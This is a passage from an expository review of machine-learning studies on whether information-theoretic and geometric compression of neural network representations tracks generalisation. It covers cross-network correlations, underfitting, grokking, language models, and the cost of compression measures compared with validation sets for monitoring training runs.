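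The benefit does not extend to every task. In regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of classes, *Geometric Properties of Neural Multivariate Regression* finds that collapse consistently makes performance worse. The collapsed networks' representations varied along fewer dimensions than the targets, so the networks had discarded too much information.

Adilova and colleagues measured clustering and mutual information in the same networks. For each pair of classes, their clustering measure is

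(Vᵢ + Vⱼ) / 2dᵢⱼ²,

averaged over all pairs. Vᵢ is the average squared distance between the representations of class i and the centre of that class, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two centres. If two classes each have V = 1 and their centres are 10 apart, the measure is 0.01. With centres 2 apart, it is 0.25. A low value therefore means tight, well-separated clusters. Doubling all the activations changes nothing, because the variances and the squared distances both increase fourfold.

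This measure and the information can disagree in the same study's toy model, which has scatter within each class and added noise. Suppose T is one number and the class centres are 10 apart. With a scatter of 0.1 and noise of 0.01, T adds 3.3 bits about the input beyond its class, and the clustering measure is about 0.0001. With a scatter of 1 and noise of 3, T adds only 0.08 bits and the measure is 0.1. The second network is more compressed despite its much looser clusters, because the noise hides most of the differences between inputs in the same class.

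### About 500 networks with two kinds of noise

The study covered eight combinations of network architecture and dataset. The datasets were four image collections (FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and a set of news articles. All the networks had noise in T.

Half of the combinations used the conditional entropy bottleneck, in which the encoder learns how much noise to add. Adilova and colleagues trained these networks with seven penalty strengths and five random seeds for each. The strongest penalties caused underfitting, and the weakest could lead to overfitting.

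In the other half, the networks used continuous dropout with Gaussian noise. Adilova and colleagues kept the amount of noise fixed because training was stable only within a narrow range of noise levels. To vary the representations, they added a term based on the clustering measure to the training objective. This term drew clusters together at one end of its range and loosened them at the other.

They ranked the networks within each combination and then pooled the ranks, so the correlations compare networks that share an architecture and a dataset. The generalisation gap here is the gap in accuracy. "Information" in the table means I(X;T|Y) for the bottleneck networks and I(X;T) for the dropout networks. The dropout figures leave out one combination, which used different random seeds.

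| Quantities compared | Bottleneck networks | Dropout networks |
|---|---|---|
| Information and test accuracy | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Information and generalisation gap | About 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Clustering measure and test accuracy | −0.88 | −0.32 |
| Information and clustering measure, test data | −0.83 | −0.28 |

The bottleneck networks that retained less information had lower test accuracy but also a somewhat smaller generalisation gap. Compression therefore looks harmful if judged only by test accuracy, and slightly helpful if judged only by the gap.

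Clustering was a much better guide to accuracy than information was in the bottleneck networks, but a poor guide in the dropout networks, where some of the more accurate ones had looser clusters. Adilova and colleagues say this agrees with earlier work by Han and colleagues, who found that generalisation does not require neural collapse. In a 2025 thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*, Cheong concludes that neither geometric nor information-theoretic compression is necessary for generalisation.

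The last row of the table goes against the expectation that the two kinds of compression occur together. Networks with tighter clusters usually kept more information about the input. This relationship was not stable either. Adilova and colleagues picked out three groups of dropout networks that differed in how well training had gone:

| Group | Outcome of training | Correlation between information and clustering measure |
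|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 | Underfitting | −0.54 |
| VGG11 on SVHN, one setting | Normal | 0.27 |
| VGG11 on SVHN, another setting | Overfitting | 0.37 |

The networks with less information had tighter clusters in two of the three groups, as the usual account predicts, but looser clusters in the underfitted group.

Adilova and colleagues suggest, based on this reversal, that generalisation may be a confounder, a common cause of both quantities. How well a network has learned its task could affect both the information it keeps and the tightness of its clusters, without either affecting the other. If so, penalising information or loosening clusters would not necessarily change generalisation in the way one would expect from the correlations.

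The three groups are weak evidence for this hypothesis. The underfitted group has a different architecture and dataset from the other two, so the change of sign may have nothing to do with generalisation. The correlations for normal training and overfitting are also similar. A stronger test would compare networks that generalise equally well and check whether the correlation disappears. Adilova and colleagues leave a proper causal analysis to later work.

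### Does underfitting explain the conflict?

A simpler explanation for the conflicting results is that I(X;T) can fall either because a network discards details that are irrelevant to the label or because it fails to learn the details that matter. Underfitted networks also tend to have small generalisation gaps, so a study that includes them can find compression together with both a small gap and low accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger offer a version of this explanation for their own results and consider it valid in many settings.

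Underfitting would explain why the bottleneck networks with less information had smaller generalisation gaps, since strong penalties caused underfitting and these networks also had lower accuracy. It also fits the results for the binary networks with a two-unit layer, which could not have learned all ten classes. Underfitting may also account for part of the correlation between I(X;T) and the gap among the 540 CIFAR-10 networks of the 2023 study, where training loss alone predicted the gap about as well as I(X;T) did.

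But the results for the large binary network on MNIST contradict it. Stronger weight decay lowered that network's accuracy, apparently through underfitting, yet I(X;T) rose. Nothnagel and Geiger call this surprising and have no explanation for it.

A possible reason is that these binary networks start training with many activation patterns, which the large network had to reduce to roughly one per digit to do well on MNIST. If strong weight decay interfered with this merging, the network would have kept several patterns for each digit, and its I(X;T) would have stayed higher. Underfitting could then raise I(X;T) in a network that fails to merge its many patterns, or lower it in one that has too few patterns to separate the classes. This would fit the table of binary networks, where correlations are mostly negative for large networks and positive for small ones. However, nobody has tested this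 explanation, and the study doesn't report the training accuracies that would show which networks were underfitted.

Another problem for the explanation is that networks can compress while overfitting. The overfitted tanh network of Saxe and colleagues compressed, and so did the 2017 networks trained on only 5% of the patterns. Such networks lose useful information but still fit their training data.

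In the dropout networks, information had almost no correlation with test accuracy or the gap. Underfitting would produce a correlation if some networks fitted the data well and others poorly, but here the training term changed the clustering without consistently raising or lowering accuracy. The near-zero correlations suggest that little of the relationship between information and generalisation remains when the quality of the fit does not vary with information.

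Comparing only networks that fit their training data perfectly rules out underfitting. Among the infinitely wide networks that Galloway and colleagues studied, those that met this condition still tended to have smaller generalisation gaps when they were more compressed, but the correlations were modest.

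## Whether compression can monitor a single training run

Someone monitoring a training run must judge from one unfinished network's measurements whether to continue training. Comparisons of finished networks are poor evidence that a measure can guide this decision, because it can rank those networks correctly by how well they generalise and still change in the wrong direction while each one trains. Several studies have recorded mutual information and performance during training.

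### Networks with a known generalisation error

With real images, test error and I(X;T) are both estimates, so errors in either could explain a mismatch between the two curves. The linear networks in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* avoid this problem. A fixed "teacher" network computes a target number for each random Gaussian input, and noise is added to the target. A "student" network, with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, learns from a limited number of these input-target pairs. Saxe and colleagues know the teacher's weights, so they can calculate the student's expected error on new examples at every epoch. This error is the variance of the teacher's noise plus a term that grows with the squared distance between the student's overall weights and the teacher's.

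One can also calculate I(X;T) exactly after assuming, for the calculation only, that the hidden layer has Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Each independent direction in the layer contributes ½ log₂(1 + s²) bits, where s is the spread of the activations in that direction divided by the spread of the noise. If s grows from 1 to 3, the contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.66 bits.

The student generalised well in one run but overtrained substantially in another, which had as many examples as inputs, meaning that its test error rose as training continued. The paper gives 100 examples for both runs, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation that overtraining is worst when the number of examples equals the number of inputs. I(X;T) followed a similar course in both runs, with no compression. A likely reason is that the weights start small and grow whether the student is fitting the teacher's rule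 or the noise, so s and the information increase in both cases.

Together with the tanh networks from the same paper, these runs cover all four combinations:

| Network | Compression during the run | Performance on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 2017 task | Yes | Good |
| Tanh, 2017 task, 30% of the data | Yes | Modest overtraining |
| Linear | No | Good |
| Linear, as many examples as inputs | No | Substantial overtraining |

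A user with only the I(X;T) curve could not tell a good run from an overtrained one of the same type. I(T;Y) did fall when the linear network overtrained, but calculating it required knowing the teacher's true rule, which an ordinary user would not.

The total, I(X;T), can also hide compression that does occur. In another linear task, 30 inputs determined the target and 70 were irrelevant. I(X;T) showed no compression phase, but the information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while the information about the other 30 increased. The network therefore discarded irrelevant detail, as expected under the compression view, but it did so while fitting the data and not in a later phase. Monitoring this requires knowing beforehand which parts of the input are irrelevant, which nobody knows for photographs.

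In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) extended this approach to large nonlinear networks. They used a formula from statistical physics that gives the entropy of very wide layers without sampling. The formula requires the weight matrices to stay random in a particular sense, so they wrote each matrix as a product of three and trained only the middle one, which is diagonal. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 500 then has 500 trainable numbers instead of 500,000.

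The inputs had 500 components and were generated from a hidden code of 100 numbers. The label was the sign of the first number, so the other 99 were irrelevant to it. With both ReLU and a piecewise-linear version of tanh, I(X;T) fell in every hidden layer for most of training, sometimes after a short rise. Two layers of the tanh-like network did not compress at first, but test accuracy still rose without lagging behind training accuracy.

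Gabrié and colleagues conclude that the link between compression and generalisation "remains elusive". Their experiment could hardly have revealed a link with the generalisation gap, because there was almost no gap. The best training and test accuracies differed by 0.4 percentage points in the ReLU network and 0.2 in the other network. The training sets typically had a few hundred times as many examples as the input had components.

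### Large convolutional networks and early stopping

*Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues, 2019) plots information planes for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Its estimator compares every pair of examples in a batch of 100. The similarity of a pair is close to 1 if the two representations nearly coincide and close to 0 if they are far apart. The eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1, replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. If all 100 representations coincide, the result is 0 bits. Ten tight, well-separated clusters of equal size give 3.32 bits, and 100 representations that are all far apart give 6.64 bits. The estimate of I(X;T) combines three such entropies, for the input X, the representation T and the two together, so it also depends on the distances between examples.

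On the training images, several layers gained information and later lost it. On the test images, the gain was just as clear, but only the output layer compressed. The network reached about 100% accuracy on the training images and about 90% on the test images. It had probably clustered training images of the same class more tightly than test images of the same class. If so, the difference between the training and test curves might indicate the generalisation gap better than either curve alone, but computing that difference would require held-out images.

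Wickstrøm and colleagues tested early stopping on a smaller, fully connected network trained on MNIST. They stopped training once validation accuracy had gone a set number of iterations without improving. With a limit of five iterations, training would end before several layers compressed. With higher limits, some compression took place before training ended. They suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting.

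This is weak evidence for such a link. An iteration appears to be one batch of 100 images. If so, five iterations are less than 1% of an epoch, and a brief chance pause in improvement could end the training. The test also doesn't show that accuracy would have fallen if training had continued, though it does show that a user who waited for I(X;T) to fall could train for longer than an early-stopping rule that tolerates only a short pause would allow.

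### Delayed generalisation

In some runs, test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training set, a phenomenon called grokking. These runs are a good test of whether compression can track generalisation within a single run. Training accuracy stays at 100% during the rise, so a measure that follows test accuracy also follows the gap between training and test accuracy.

Adilova and colleagues cite *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* for a link between grokking, neural collapse and compression. That paper rescales the representations so that the largest has length 1. Its central quantity is the within-class variance v, the average squared distance between a class's rescaled representations and their centre.

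Suppose there are two classes, and each class centre lies at a distance m from the decision boundary, on the correct side. The test error is then at most

1 / (1 + m²/v).

With m = 0.5, this limit on the error is 50% for v = 0.25, 9% for v = 0.025 and 1% for v = 0.0025. The variance v also limits the redundant information, I(X;T|Y), to v/(2σ²) nats if T contains Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Tighter classes have a smaller v, which lowers both limits, but the error and the redundant information don't necessarily fall with them.

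The paper also offers an explanation for the delay. It proves, for a restricted type of network, that the time needed to fit the training set does not depend on the strength of weight decay. In these networks, the time allowed for the classes to tighten is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so with a tenth of the weight decay, tightening can take ten times as long.

In the main experiment, a four-layer ReLU network learned MNIST from starting weights eight times larger than usual, a known way to produce grokking. After 100,000 steps, it had 100% training accuracy and 88% test accuracy. The within-class variance of the training examples fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted its training set. This held at every strength of weight decay, and stronger decay made both changes happen earlier. The estimated redundant information fell at about the same time,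 or slightly later when decay was strong.

Compression accompanied or followed the rise in test accuracy. It could have confirmed that the network was generalising, but a validation set would have shown this at least as early. The information estimate was also rough. It required reducing the variables to four dimensions, and it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

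The within-class variance is a more promising monitor, because it takes little computation and needs only the training examples and their labels. The paper recommends tracking it to decide whether further training will help, but the result may not carry over to networks with ordinary starting weights. A user who relied on the variance alone could overestimate generalisation, because a network that memorises random labels may also form tight clusters on its training set. They could also underestimate it, because Han and colleagues found that networks can generalise without neural collapse.

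### Language models

In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained small transformers to translate sentences into formal expressions, for example turning questions about films into database queries. They evaluated the models on ordinary validation data and on a harder test set that combined familiar words in new ways.

On the film questions, accuracy on the training and validation data reached its maximum by about step 1,000. The representations then compressed slowly over thousands of steps. The model began to succeed on the harder test about 10,000 steps after mastering the ordinary data. Compression began before this improvement but after ordinary generalisation was complete, so it could not have been tracking the usual generalisation gap. At most, it was a sign of generalisation to a different kind of data.

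Even that reading has only modest support. At the end of training, the medium-sized model averaged 7.6% accuracy on the harder film questions and 27.8% on the harder test for the other task. Conklin and Smith measured compression by dividing the range of each dimension of the representation into equal-width bins and averaging the dimensions' entropies. This average ignores relationships between dimensions. It ended at about 95% of its maximum in both tasks, so the representations were still spread widely. Anything else that changed slowly after step 1,000 would also have preceded the improvement.

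Across ten runs on the film questions, those that did better on the harder test also separated different pairs of neighbouring words more cleanly in their representations, with a correlation of 0.65. Conklin and Smith do not report a similar correlation for compression. They explain the slow compression as a way for representations to become robust to the random updates that continue after the loss has stopped falling.

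Conklin and colleagues also found slow compression in the much larger OLMo2 7B, but they related it to performance only across different models, not across points in one run. They found that open models compress differently from one another, probably because their data and training recipes differ. A curve that is normal for one model could indicate a problem in another, so a user would need curves from similar runs for comparison.

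The generalisation gap also matters less in this kind of training. Language models often train on most of their text only once, so the loss on each new batch is already measured on unseen text. A compression measure would be more useful if it could predict, partway through training, how well the finished model will perform on other tasks.

### Sensitivity to small changes in training

If two training recipes produce equally good networks, a reliable monitor should give similar readings for both. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that many measures of generalisation fail this test. One is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output. They tracked it in a ResNet-50, a large image classifier, trained on FashionMNIST.

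With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the network reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27, and the path norm then slowly declined from around 500. With Adam, another common training algorithm, at the same learning rate, the network reached 100% at about epoch 114. The path norm climbed from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after that point. The two runs had comparable test error, but a user who trusted the path norm would have drawn opposite conclusions about them.

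Zhang and Louis focus mainly on weight-based measures and do not test mutual information, but estimates of I(X;T) have similar weaknesses. Estimates with fixed bins are affected by the scale of the activations, which can keep growing after the network has fitted its training set because more confident outputs still lower the usual loss. Adaptive bins avoid this problem, but the results for Chelombiev and colleagues' ReLU networks still varied with the random starting weights.

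A measure can also pass the stability test but be useless for monitoring a run because it never changes during training. The number of parameters is one example, and the true I(X;T) of a deterministic network on a finite dataset is usually another.

Zhang and Louis also propose that a valid measure should not drift indefinitely after training error reaches zero. If applied too strictly, this criterion would rule out a measure that correctly tracks grokking, in which test accuracy changes long after training error reaches zero. A better test would be whether the measure keeps changing after test error has settled.

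A monitor with a good average correlation with generalisation over past runs could still be consistently wrong in a new one. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues) tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of trained networks, which differed in width, depth, learning rate or the amount of training data. For every measure, there was some change of settings where it got the direction of the change in generalisation wrong every time.

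### Cost and comparison with a validation set

Estimating I(X;T) at each checkpoint requires running examples through the network, as measuring validation accuracy does, and then further computation. For VGG16, Wickstrøm and colleagues initially tried 300 settings of the similarity measure for each layer and batch, and later 100. They chose the setting that best matched the class labels, so their estimate requires labels, although I(X;T) is defined without them.

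Other estimators need the distance between every pair of examples, which is about 500,000 distances for 1,000 examples and 50 million for 10,000. Gabrié and colleagues used only 1,000 examples because of the computation this requires. They also compared two such estimators with their formula on ReLU networks with random weights. As the weights grew, the estimated entropy rose about twice as fast as it should have.

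Adilova and colleagues trained a separate neural network to estimate I(X;T) for their dropout networks. Anyone monitoring a run this way would have to retrain or update the estimator at each checkpoint. Adilova and colleagues also had too few examples per class to estimate I(X;T|Y) reliably, although removing the information about the label is one of the main improvements the third view proposes.

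Prequential regret avoids estimating mutual information but can require much more computation than an ordinary run. Yang and colleagues describe it as "computable from the training trajectory alone", but the trajectory has to pass through a series of growing portions of the training set. An ordinary run uses the whole set from the start, so its records are not enough to compute the regret. With 15,000 images and 40 portions of steadily increasing size, the portions add up to about eight times the full training set. If the network trained for the same number of epochs on each, it would need about as much computation as eight ordinary runs. Starting each network from the previous one's weights, as Yang and colleagues do, may reduce this.

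This computation gives only one value, for the end of training. To plot the regret against epochs, a user could train a separate network from scratch on each portion and save every network after each epoch. Yang and colleagues' method takes less computation, but it starts each network after the first with weights that have already fitted most of its data, so that network's first epoch differs greatly from the first epoch of an ordinary run.

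Using the validation labels for training helps little when labels are plentiful, since 1,000 examples are only 2% of a set of 50,000. It helps much more when there are only 200 labelled medical scans. Holding out 50 of them removes a quarter of the training data, and if the true accuracy is 90%, the accuracy estimate from those 50 scans has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Some estimators of I(X;T) could use unlabelled scans instead.

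Compression accompanied good performance in some of Saxe and colleagues' tanh networks and overtraining in others, so someone monitoring a single run would still need held-out labels to tell which one it indicated.

A compression measure might help alongside a validation set when the network will later face a different kind of data. In Conklin and Smith's experiment, ordinary validation accuracy reached its ceiling thousands of steps before the harder skill appeared, so early stopping would have ended training too soon. The network was still compressing at that point, which might have been a reason to continue. A small validation set of harder examples would test for the skill more directly, but it could detect the skill only once it had begun to appear.

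Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a held-out set gives a sharp estimate of the error but does not explain it. Measures of compression may still help to explain why networks generalise, even if they are poor monitors. None of the studies of compression during training uses I(X;T) to decide when to stop and then compares the resulting test accuracy with that obtained using a validation set. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* makes this comparison for its own measure.
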